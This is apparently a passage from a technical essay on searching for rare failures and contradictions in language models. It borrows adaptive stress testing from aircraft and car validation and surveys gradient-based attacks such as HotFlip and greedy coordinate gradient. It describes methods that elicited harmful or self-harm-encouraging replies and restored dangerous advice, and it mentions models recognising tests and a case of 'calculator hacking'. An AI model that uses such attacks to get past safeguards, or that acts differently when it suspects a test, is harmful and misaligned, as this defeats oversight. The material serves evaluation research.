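Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model will behave differently because it recognizes a test. If it does, a random sample of obvious tests would give the wrong rate. When asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but at least 98.9% of the cases in every group of conventional tests.

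For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of the zero-failure bound. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of 20, so the bound is $20/n$ instead of $3/n$. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, which gives a limit of 2.86 in 100,000, compared with 0.43 in 100,000 from the simple formula. Even the weaker limit assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, and the only evidence for that is the earlier discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

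OpenAI says the lowest failure rate the method can practically measure is about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For failures that rare, the company still relies on tests designed to find them.

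## The view that rare violations must be searched for, as in testing aircraft and cars

A tester who can tell which runs came close to failing can search near those runs for a very rare failure, rather than wait for one to turn up in a random sample. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars do this by running the system in a simulator, measuring how close each run came to disaster, and using the measurements to choose the next run. The argument for testing AI models the same way is that a contradiction is worth finding however rare it is. Even if the failure rate is unknown, a single contradiction refutes the claim that a model is consistent, and a developer can study it and try to fix the cause.

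*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) attributes the poor performance of random simulation on mature systems to the fact that an accident may require a particular series of events, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with their length. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated drivers who brake unexpectedly hard with probability 0.001 in each 0.18-second time step. If a crash required hard braking at three particular steps, it would happen in about one run in a billion.

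Most of these engineers use black-box search, which relies only on a system's inputs and outputs, often because they can't observe anything else. Lee and colleagues, for example, received prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system as compiled software and couldn't read its internal state. Outside testers of commercial language models are in much the same position.

### Finding a failure, the likeliest failure, and the failure rate

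*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a series of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the actions of other drivers, and let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be its probability. A simulator turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a course of events $f(\mathbf{x})$, which either satisfies or violates the requirement $\psi$.

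| Task | What the tester computes |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any $\mathbf{x}$ such that $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The $\mathbf{x}$ with the largest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among those with $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ |
| Failure probability estimation | $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big]$ |

In the driving simulation, another driver does nothing unusual at a given step with probability 0.976, brakes moderately with probability 0.01 and brakes hard with probability 0.001. Suppose that in a ten-step run the car crashes in only two cases: the driver brakes hard at step four, or brakes moderately at steps three and four, and in both cases does nothing unusual at the other steps. The first case has probability $0.001 \times 0.976^9 \approx 0.00080$ and the second $0.01^2 \times 0.976^8 \approx 0.00008$. Falsification may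 return either case, while most-likely failure analysis returns the first because it is more probable. The failure probability is the sum of the two, about 0.00089.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. For example, a thousand different failures, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to one in a thousand. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their method can converge to a local optimum instead.

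Car testers care how likely an accident is because some accidents are unavoidable. As Lee and colleagues note, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and a search that ignores probability may return that case. This reason doesn't apply to contradictions, because a model that breaks a hard consistency rule on valid inputs is always at fault, however strange the inputs. Likelihood still matters for deciding what to fix first, since contradictions do more harm on questions that people actually ask.

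### Turning a requirement into a number

A search needs to know which of two passing runs came closer to failing. Engineers get this from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. It has a symbol for "always", $\Box$, and one for "eventually", $\Diamond$. If $d_t$ is the distance in metres to the car ahead at time $t$, the requirement to keep at least five metres' distance is $\Box(d_t \ge 5)$. Its robustness is the smallest margin during the run:

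$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 5).$$

Suppose the distances in one run are 12, 9, 7.1, 6.2, 6.8 and 9 metres. The robustness is $6.2 - 5 = 1.2$, so the car passed with 1.2 metres to spare. In another run the car ahead brakes harder, and the distances are 12, 9, 6.5, 4.6, 5.2 and 8 metres. The robustness is −0.4, which is negative because the car broke the requirement. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish the first run from one in which the car never came within fifty metres of anything.

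Longer requirements follow a few rules. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. "And" takes the minimum of the two parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. In aviation, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. To avoid one, the aircraft must always have enough separation in at least one direction, so with horizontal distance $h_t$ and vertical distance $v_t$ the robustness is

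$$\rho = \min_t\,\max(h_t - 500,\; v_t - 100).$$

Two aircraft that pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically have a margin of $\max(-100, 30) = 30$ feet. The formula gives a foot of vertical distance the same weight as a foot of horizontal distance, although horizontal gaps are usually far larger than vertical ones. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges in advance.

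Consistency rules already provide this kind of guide, because each has a violation score. The margin $\tau - V$ behaves like robustness, where $V$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold above which the tester counts a failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to an event and 0.65 to its negation, the score is 0.15 and the margin is 0.05. If it assigns 0.80 to the negation instead, the score is 0.30 and the margin is −0.10, which counts as a failure.

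### How the optimizers choose the next run

For example, a search might vary how the driver ahead accelerates and brakes at each of ten time steps. Each input is then a list of ten accelerations, say between −3 and 3 metres per second squared, and the aim is to find the input with the lowest robustness.

Simulated annealing changes one list a little at a time. If a random change lowers the robustness, the algorithm keeps it. If the change raises the robustness from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the algorithm keeps it anyway with probability

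$$e^{-\beta(\rho' - \rho)}.$$

The search has a 37% chance of accepting a change that makes the run safer by one metre when $\beta = 1$, and less than a 1% chance when $\beta = 5$. Testers usually start with a low $\beta$, so that the search doesn't get stuck, and raise it as the search continues. When the inputs have limits, the algorithm can pick a random direction, work out how far it can move that way within the limits, and choose a point in that range.

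A genetic algorithm simulates many lists and selects pairs of parents, favouring those with low robustness. It might then join the first six numbers of one parent to the last four of the other, alter a few at random, and repeat the process with the offspring. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge on the worst case, but Corso and colleagues say it can work well when the space of inputs is very large. Fluri and colleagues used a search of this type on chess positions.

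The cross-entropy method adjusts the probability distribution that runs are drawn from. The tester might draw 1,000 runs, keep the 100 with the lowest robustness, and refit the distribution to those. If many of the 100 include hard braking at step four, the next 1,000 runs will contain more of it. Corso and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual share to keep. The tester keeps the worst runs whether or not they failed, because the first 1,000 may contain no crashes, which would leave nothing to fit. The full method also weights each run to correct for the shift in the distribution, so that the results can be used to estimate a failure rate.

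Bayesian optimization suits tests that take a lot of time or money to run. It fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and uses it to predict the robustness of each untried input, with an uncertainty. Suppose one input has a predicted robustness of 1.0 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second has the safer prediction, but it has about a 9% chance of falling below zero, while the first has practically none. An algorithm looking for failures would therefore test the second, add the result to its data and refit the model. Bayesian optimization can also allow for noisy results, but Gaussian processes become impractical when inputs have many dimensions or there are many data points.

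### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a series of choices by collecting rewards. Here the program controls the environment. At every step it chooses a disturbance $x$, given the current state $s$ of the simulation, and receives the reward

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

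where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole series of disturbances. Of two runs that end in failure, the likelier therefore earns the higher total.

The bonus must be large enough for a crash to score higher than a run without one. In the braking example, the likelier crash has a log-probability of about −7.1 and the other about −9.4, while a run with no disturbances has −0.2. If the bonus were zero, an undisturbed run that missed by three metres would total −3.2, which is higher than either crash, and the program would learn not to disturb the car. Lee and colleagues prevent this by making the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty large. Koren and colleagues get the same effect by penalising every run that ends without a failure. In their example of a car approaching a pedestrian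 crossing, the penalty was 100,000 plus a large multiple of the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term led the program to move the pedestrian towards the car early in training, well before it had found a collision.

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, an aircraft system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to replace the older TCAS. They couldn't read or set the simulator's internal state, so they controlled the seeds of its random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the program could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

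They chose seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a seed for the next time step, and a path from the root is a partial flight. At a point that the search has visited $N(s)$ times, it follows the seed with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward collected after choosing seed $x$, $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has chosen it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected seeds. After 100 visits, a seed tried four times gets a bonus of $1.07c$, compared with $0.34c$ for a seed tried forty times. On reaching a new point, the algorithm completes the flight with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It introduces new seeds slowly, because otherwise it would hardly ever try the same one twice and the averages would mean little.

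The researchers used the method on simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the near collisions they found to the developers. Koren and colleagues reproduce one in which the pilots' responses to the system's instructions brought the aircraft too close together.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewards the program when ACAS X, the newer system, fails and TCAS doesn't. This is the closest parallel to a search for contradictions. A consistency test gives related inputs to one model, whereas this method gives the same encounter to two systems. Both search for cases where the outputs diverge, and the tester can compare those outputs without knowing the right answer.

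### What carries over to contradictions

Most parts of a driving test have a counterpart in a consistency test.

| Testing a car | Testing for contradictions |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Consistency rule |
| Robustness | Threshold minus violation score |
| Disturbances in the simulator | Valid transformations of an input |
| Probability of the disturbances | Reference distribution over inputs |
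| Crash | Violation above the threshold |

Some of the transformations build the set of related inputs, as when a tester mirrors a chess position or negates a question. Others move the search from one set to the next, as when the tester shifts a pawn or changes the date in a question. A new date may change the correct answer, but the test still works as long as the tester negates the changed question. In a paraphrase test, every variant must mean the same as the original.

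Chess suits this kind of search well. A program can check whether a position is legal, mirroring it is always valid, and an evaluation takes little computation. Language models are harder to search. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setting for falsification, in which the input is a list of real numbers within fixed limits. Its method for estimating whether failures remain also assumes that robustness is locally continuous, so that a small change in the input usually makes a small change in the result.

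Text has neither property. Braking a tenth of a second later changes the gap between two cars slightly, but inserting "not" into a question should turn a forecast of 0.9 into 0.1. Two sentences have no midpoint, and counting changed words is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Text also has many more possibilities. In the driving simulation, each car had 900 possible states after rounding, so five cars had about $6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, and the researchers had to split the problem into pairs of cars. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ twenty-word strings.

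Random variation in a model's answers can also look like inconsistency. Suppose a model's forecasts are consistent on average, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 1,000 negation pairs, about five would have a violation score above 0.2 by chance, and a search for high scores would return those five and continue near them. The tester therefore has to repeat high-scoring questions before using them to guide the search. Lee and colleagues could avoid this problem because fixing the random seeds fixed the outcome, but the user of a hosted language model may not have that control.

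Every step of testing a conversational AI agent costs money, including repeating tests. A simple driving simulation can run many thousands of times on one computer, but a test of a conversational agent may need one call to a language model to write it, several more to run it and another to judge the result. A budget of a few hundred attempts is generally too small for methods that learn from thousands of failures.

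A single question also lacks the step-by-step structure that adaptive stress testing exploits, but a tester can create that structure by building the input through a series of edits. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied Monte Carlo tree search to changes in the prompts of language models that act as planners. The search found scenarios, sensor configurations and wordings that made the models very uncertain or even caused a crash. A tester could replace the paper's measure of uncertainty with a violation score.

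### Letting a language model write the tests

Random edits to a sentence usually produce nonsense, so several recent searches write their inputs with a language model, which can produce sensible variations. They keep the older methods for deciding where to look next.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search in this way. Each node records a question, a verified correct answer, the target model's answer and whether the target was wrong. The search alternates between broad and local modes, and favours rarely explored nodes that have led to failures. The method needs a correct answer for every question, which nobody can supply when the target knows more than the testers. A consistency rule could replace the correct answer without changing the rest of the search.

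Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, tested customer-service agents with a fixed number of tests. One model talks to the agent and extracts statements about its policy, for example that a bank customer must give two of four personal details before the agent changes the account. A second model combines a statement with an instruction such as "omit one required input" to write a test, such as one where a customer gives only a date of birth and asks for a higher cash withdrawal limit. In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, and a run could try only 400 of them.

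Lin and colleagues chose the statement least like those already tested and used a bandit algorithm to choose the instruction. The algorithm divides its tries between instructions that have succeeded and instructions it has rarely tried. An instruction succeeds when it yields a usable test and the agent fails that test. This method is much simpler than the reinforcement learning in adaptive stress testing, and can learn something from 400 attempts.

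### Training a model to investigate another

Instead of prompting a general model for ideas, a tester can train one specifically to find inputs that produce a given behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call the result an investigator model. It receives a description of a reply $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ intended to make the target model $m$ give that reply. The training objective for the investigator $p_\theta$ is

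$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m).$$

The first term is high when the prompts work, and the second, the entropy of the investigator's output, is high when the prompts vary. The third penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability as text, because earlier automated attacks often produced gibberish.

Training started from ordinary prompts. The researchers recorded the target's replies and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply, which was easy because they already had the correct prompts. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for the same desired reply, and they trained it towards whichever made that reply more probable. The investigator often ended up just asking the target to repeat a sentence, which works but reveals nothing interesting. They therefore trained further versions with a penalty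 on any prompt that earlier versions were likely to write. A later version instead wrote a heading or the start of a quotation that led into the desired sentence.

When both $\beta$s equal one, the ideal investigator produces prompts in proportion to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. It therefore tends to produce prompts that are both natural as text and effective, much as adaptive stress testing rewards disturbances that are both likely and harmful. But $p_m(x)$ is the probability the target model assigns to the text, which may differ a good deal from how often users write it. The method elicited hallucinations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 85% of the time, and obtained harmful replies for every request in a subset of a standard test set.

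Rare behaviours are harder to train on, because the investigator almost never succeeds and so gets almost no reward. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that also took part in the work on investigators, describes a remedy in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Another model, the proposal model, supplies replies that show the behaviour, and the researchers use them to calculate a lower bound on how strongly a prompt inclines the target towards it. Transluce calls this the propensity bound. The basic inequality behind bounds of this type is short. Let $B$ be the behaviour, and let $q$ be a proposal model that writes only replies showing $B$. Then

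$$\log \Pr(B \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour in one reply in a million and another in one reply in 100,000. A thousand samples from each would probably contain no example, so the two prompts would look equally useless. The right-hand side can still be higher for the second prompt, so the training can favour it. But the right-hand side can also be far below the true value if the target would express the behaviour in words that the proposal model rarely produces. A tester can calculate it only with access to the probabilities that the target assigns to words, which some commercial services withhold.

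According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used the bound in 2025 to search for realistic prompts that brought out specified behaviours in open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It found ordinary-seeming messages that led models to encourage self-harm. Schwettmann says that such a search shows which situations bring out a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. *CART* (2026), which describes another adaptive search, gives the same caution about where its search concentrated. Eshra and colleagues wanted to estimate a probability, so they fixed a distribution over prompts.

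An investigator for contradictions would write a question, a fixed procedure would generate the related questions, and the violation score would be the reward. That reward might be less sparse than Transluce's, because small inconsistencies are common even in strong models and the investigator could learn from them before it found a large one.

### Checking that the inputs are valid

A search for high violation scores also tends to find badly built tests. Suppose a model writes negations for forecasting questions, and pairs "Will the Senate pass the bill before July?" with "Will the Senate reject the bill before July?" The Senate may not vote at all, so a sensible forecaster could answer 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1, and the gap of 0.5 would put the pair near the top of the list even though the forecaster made no mistake.

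Bad tests can produce false violations even without a search. Suppose 2% of the negations are wrong, half of those produce a high score, and the model truly contradicts itself on one pair in a thousand. Then about ten of every eleven apparent violations are false. A search raises this proportion, because once the optimizer has found that swapping "not pass" for "reject" raises the score, it will generate more pairs of that kind, and a trained investigator will learn the swap as a strategy.

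Repeated paraphrasing can also change a question's meaning. If each rewording has a 98% chance of preserving the meaning, a chain of twenty has only about a 67% chance of preserving it throughout, so the last version may be a different question even though each change looked harmless. The tester should therefore compare each candidate with the original question rather than with the previous version.

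Lin and colleagues' results suggest how often generated tests go wrong. In their method, the model can reject a pair when the instruction doesn't apply to the statement, and a separate check removes statements that the agent's replies don't support. Another model with access to the agent's policy then audited the finished tests and accepted between 74.3% and 88.3%, depending on the domain, as valid tests of a boundary in the agent's behaviour. For between 62.7% and 83.3%, the agent's written instructions, code or knowledge base explicitly defined what the agent should do. These were tests of policy, so the percentages don't transfer directly to paraphrases or negations.

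Fixed transformations avoid much of the problem. A program that adds "It is not the case that" to a clear statement will rarely get the negation wrong, though it limits the search to stilted wording. To allow freer wording, the tester can check validity during the search. Corso and colleagues describe driving tests that penalize simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws, and a search over text could similarly reject any question that a checking model judges not to be a true paraphrase or negation. The search may then find questions that the checker misjudges instead of real contradictions in the target model, so someone other than the checker has to examine the violations. People can do this by hand when a search returns fifty candidates.

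## The view that search should use the model's internals

Supporters of white-box search, which uses internal signals such as gradients and attention weights, argue that black-box search will miss the rarest contradictions because it has to try changes to a question one at a time. A tester who can see inside the model can estimate from a single run how every possible change would affect the answer.

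Printed answers can also hide how close a model came to giving a different answer. Suppose a model gives forecasts in steps of five percentage points and answers "40%" to two versions of a question. The probability that it would print "45%" might be 2% for the first version and 30% for the second. A tester who sees these probabilities would continue the search from the second version, but the answers alone give no reason to prefer it.

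### How a contradiction gets a gradient

A gradient measures how fast a score changes as each number in the input changes. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, but a tester uses them to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed.

Language models turn each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $y_i = f(x_i)$ be the model's answer to question $i$ in a linked set, $e_i$ the embeddings of that question's tokens, and $V(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ the violation score. By the chain rule,

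$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial y_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial e_i}.$$

The first factor is the effect of the answer on the violation, and the second is the effect of the words on the answer.

In the earlier election example, with $A$ for the presidency and $B$ for the popular vote, the violation was a gap between $\Pr(B\mid A)\Pr(A)=0.7\times0.5$ and $\Pr(A\mid B)\Pr(B)=0.8\times0.4$. Per unit increase in each probability, the gap grows by 0.7 for $\Pr(A)$ and 0.5 for $\Pr(B\mid A)$, and shrinks by 0.8 for $\Pr(B)$ and 0.4 for $\Pr(A\mid B)$. The tester therefore uses the gradient to reword all four questions together, raising the first two answers and lowering the other two. If the party's name appears in all four questions, the tester adds up its four gradients to judge a new name by its effect on the whole set.

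Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, searched for contradictions this way in models that predict missing facts in a database. If a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal, a cat must be an animal. With $\phi(h_1,h_2)$ as the model's score for "1 is a 2", their violation score was

$$V = \max\big(0,\; \min\{\phi(h_1,h_2),\,\phi(h_2,h_3)\} - \phi(h_1,h_3)\big).$$

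If the model scores the two premises 0.9 and 0.7 and the conclusion 0.2, the violation is 0.5. The search moved all three embeddings up the gradient together and pulled them back into the permitted range after each step. Earlier methods had checked the rule on random entities, many of which already satisfied it. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) similarly converts logical rules about sentences into differentiable scores. Both papers used the scores mainly to train models to be more consistent.

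The embeddings that Minervini and colleagues found don't have to belong to any real entity. That is fine for training, but a tester needs a question that somebody could type.

A language model also writes its forecast as text, and no gradient passes through the step that picks the likeliest token. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, got round this by choosing an output in advance and raising its log-probability. For a contradiction, the tester could choose "90%" as the answer to both a question $x$ and its negation $\bar{x}$, and maximize

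$$\log p(\text{90\%} \mid x) + \log p(\text{90\%} \mid \bar{x}).$$

Once both probabilities pass one half, a model that always prints the likeliest token is certain to contradict itself.

### Ranking word swaps

Text is hard to search with gradients because tokens are discrete. A gradient step may lead to a point between the embeddings of "France" and "Japan" that doesn't correspond to any word.

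Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only to rank the available swaps. If $g$ is the gradient of the score at one position, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta V \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

A forward and a backward pass through the model give $g$ for every position, and ranking all the swaps then takes only multiplication.

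Suppose a model gives 0.15 to "Brazil will win the next World Cup" and 0.87 to "It is not the case that Brazil will win the next World Cup". The sum is 1.02, so the violation score is 0.02. Suppose also that each embedding has two numbers and Brazil's is $(0.4, 0.2)$. The gradient for the country's name is $(0.3, -0.1)$ in the first statement and $(-0.1, 0.2)$ in the second, which add up to $(0.2, 0.1)$. If Japan's embedding is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the estimated change in the score is $0.5\times0.2 - 0.1\times0.1 = 0.09$, for an estimated new score of 0.11. With France at $(0.5, 0.6)$ and Ghana at $(0.1, 0.9)$, the estimated new scores are 0.08 and 0.03. The tester then runs the model on the two countries with the highest estimates, Japan and France.

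| New country | Estimated score | Answers when tested | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.11 | 0.05 and 0.98 | 0.03 |
| France | 0.08 | 0.16 and 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Ghana | 0.03 | Not tested | |

The gradient estimate ranked Japan first, but France gives the larger violation, so a search that used only the top-ranked word would have chosen the wrong word. The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the model near the current word, and other words can be far from it.

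Even with the extra runs, this method takes far less computation. A 20-token question and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow a million single-token swaps, so testing each one on a negation pair would take two million runs. Testing only the best 64 takes 128 runs, plus a forward and a backward pass for each question.

Jones and colleagues improved the ranking by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. They compared methods on prompts meant to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce a particular three-token output. On outputs that at least one method produced, theirs succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for an older method that ranked with a single gradient.

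Adding up the effects of single swaps misses effects that depend on a combination of swaps. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which uses gradients to build distributions for importance sampling, gives the example of an output that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the input match. Changing either token alone may do nothing. Ebrahimi and colleagues recalculated the gradient after each swap and kept several partly changed texts as candidates, which helps if the first swap makes some difference by itself.

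Swaps can also change the meaning of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues made a news classifier that read text letter by letter misclassify more than 90% of articles, even when they required the wrong answer to have 90% confidence. With a film-review classifier that read whole words, they allowed swaps only between words with similar meanings and the same part of speech, and succeeded on 2% of reviews. Paraphrase tests have the same difficulty, because the swaps must preserve meaning. A negation test allows many more swaps. Replacing Brazil with France in both questions, for example, changes the meaning of both but leaves one the negation of the other.

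Ranking and testing is still the usual method on open models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used a version called greedy coordinate gradient to look for a 20-token instruction that would bring back dangerous advice in models trained not to give it. At each step the search tried 64 token swaps, drawn from the 128 best-ranked tokens at each position, and kept the best. It succeeded on Gemma and OLMo but not on Qwen. A separate check of whether the search worked at all succeeded in only four of six cases, so the search may have missed a weakness in Qwen.

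### Mixing words and then rounding

The other standard approach lets a position hold a mixture of words during the search. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every token $j$ in the vocabulary a share $\pi_j$ and fed the model the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j \pi_j e_j$. Shares can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. The shares come from the formula

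$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + r_j)/T)}{\sum_k \exp((\theta_k + r_k)/T)},$$

where the search adjusts the numbers $\theta_j$, $r_j$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. As $T$ falls, each draw comes closer to a single word. In a consistency test, the same shares would fill the country's place in both the question and its negation.

At the end, the tester has to turn the mixtures back into words. A blend of 60% France and 40% Japan might score 0.20, while France alone scores 0.13 and Japan 0.03. Such blends never occur in ordinary use, and the model may behave differently on them than on any real word. To deal with this, Guo and colleagues drew many texts from the final shares and tested each until one worked. Gaiński (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, attributes much of the drop in score to converting every position to a word at once. His method fixes some of the words and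 lets the remaining mixtures adjust before it fixes more.

Mixing worked well on text classifiers. Guo and colleagues used it to cut one news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, while a leading black-box attack had cut it to 10.6%. But when Jones and colleagues tested Guo's method on GPT-2, it succeeded on only 4% of the target outputs, compared with 58% for their own method. An attack on a classifier only has to push the text across the boundary between a few categories, whereas the GPT-2 test required three exact tokens in a row. A search for a precise pair of forecasts is more like the GPT-2 test.

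### Attention and activations

Attention weights are a weaker guide. When a language model processes a token, it draws information from other positions in the text, and the weights are the shares it draws from each. Suppose a forecasting question comes with five background facts, and one of them gets 45% of the weight. A tester limited to ten rewordings might use them all on that fact.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes a 2018 attack on question-answering systems that used attention to pick the most important sentence or word. Fluri and colleagues similarly reworded the fact with the most attention in human-rights cases. Attention suggests where to make a change, but not which change to make. It is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a model can draw heavily on a passage in one layer and hardly use it later. Deleting the fact and checking whether the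 answer changes is more direct, but requires another run.

A tester with a theory about what causes a contradiction can search for inputs that produce the suspected internal activity. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo often overlooked the word "not". If researchers had found an internal signal that tracks negation in that model, they could have searched for questions that contain the word but leave the signal weak. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for searches of this kind, points out that black-box methods write fluent text but can't target a chosen internal activation.

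### Where gradients fail

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A tester can calculate the gradient of the answer with the reasoning held fixed, but a different country in the question would lead to different reasoning. The average forecast over possible chains $c$ has the gradient

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_c[y] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\nabla y(x,c) + y(x,c)\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x)\big].$$

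The second term accounts for the change in reasoning. It sums contributions from every token in the chain, often thousands, and varies so much between samples that a usable estimate may need a great many of them. With that many samples, the gradient loses much of its advantage over simply trying the swaps.

Tree search causes a similar problem in chess. A change in the starting position can alter which continuations the engine Leela explores, and a gradient through its neural network doesn't capture that. The tester could look for contradictions in the network alone, but many would disappear when the network is used with search, because Leela is more consistent when it searches more nodes.

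Some violation scores are flat. Fluri and colleagues' monotonicity score depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't change until two of them swap places, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a model predicts that 8,000, 9,500, 9,600, 11,000 and 12,000 people will have climbed Everest by five successive dates. A more useful score would track the smallest increase between dates, here 100, which the search could then try to push below zero. Minervini and colleagues' score is also flat wherever the model obeys the rule, because the formula cuts it off at zero, but removing the cutoff for the search fixes this.

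Optimized text is also often meaningless. Jones and colleagues describe many of their prompts as unnatural or gibberish. Gibberish has no negation, so high forecasts for a gibberish string and its supposed opposite don't contradict each other. To get more natural prompts, Jones and colleagues fixed the opening words and added a reward for text that is likely under a language model. Guo and colleagues also rewarded fluency, along with similarity to the original text.

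These rewards compete with the violation score. *ADAPT* (2026) describes evolutionary prompt optimization, which keeps a population of prompts and gives each a different balance between fluency and effect. The results range from fluent prompts with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect. A tester could choose the prompt that causes the worst violation among those a reader can still understand. A search can also learn to fool a network that checks its inputs or outputs, as happened to Jones and colleagues with classifiers of toxic text. They avoided this by having a classifier rate each token separately in advance and then combining the ratings. It may be safer in consistency tests to let the search fill only certain blanks, such as a country or a date, in human-written questions.

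Most of the strongest models are closed, so outside testers can't calculate their gradients. Some methods use a language model's criticism of a prompt as a "textual gradient", but *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the comparison to gradients.

### Borrowing gradients from an open model

A tester without access to a model's internals can search an open model and try the results on the closed one. This works when the two share weaknesses, as models trained on similar data often do.

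*Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) provides the best evidence on contradictions. It studies models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If a model says that sentence $a$ contradicts sentence $b$, it should also say that $b$ contradicts $a$. In one case, changing a few words in one sentence of a pair raised the score for violating this rule from 0.00 to 0.99. The changed sentence was "A dog is swimming outside", and the other was "A dog swims in the water".

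They then picked the 100 sentence pairs on which a model called DAM was most inconsistent, added the same pairs in reverse order and gave the full set to a different model, ESIM. ESIM's accuracy was 72%, compared with 87% on ordinary pairs. When the pairs were chosen for ESIM and given to DAM, DAM's accuracy fell from 86% to 56%. Some of the drop may come from the reversed pairs, which are unlike the ordinary test data. The figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the second model repeated the same contradiction.

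Prompts that make one language model fail only sometimes work on a model of a different size. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 prompts that had made GPT-2, a much smaller model, write a toxic comment. GPT-3 produced the same first token for half of them and a toxic reply for a fifth. That success rate is still very useful if random questions cause a failure only once in 100,000 tries. Guo and colleagues' shares suit this approach because a tester can draw as many candidate texts from them as needed and needs to see only the closed model's final answers.

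A contradiction that transfers to the closed model is as real as any other, because it appears in the closed model's own answers. If nothing transfers, the tester has learned little about the closed model, because its weak points may be different.

### From search to proof

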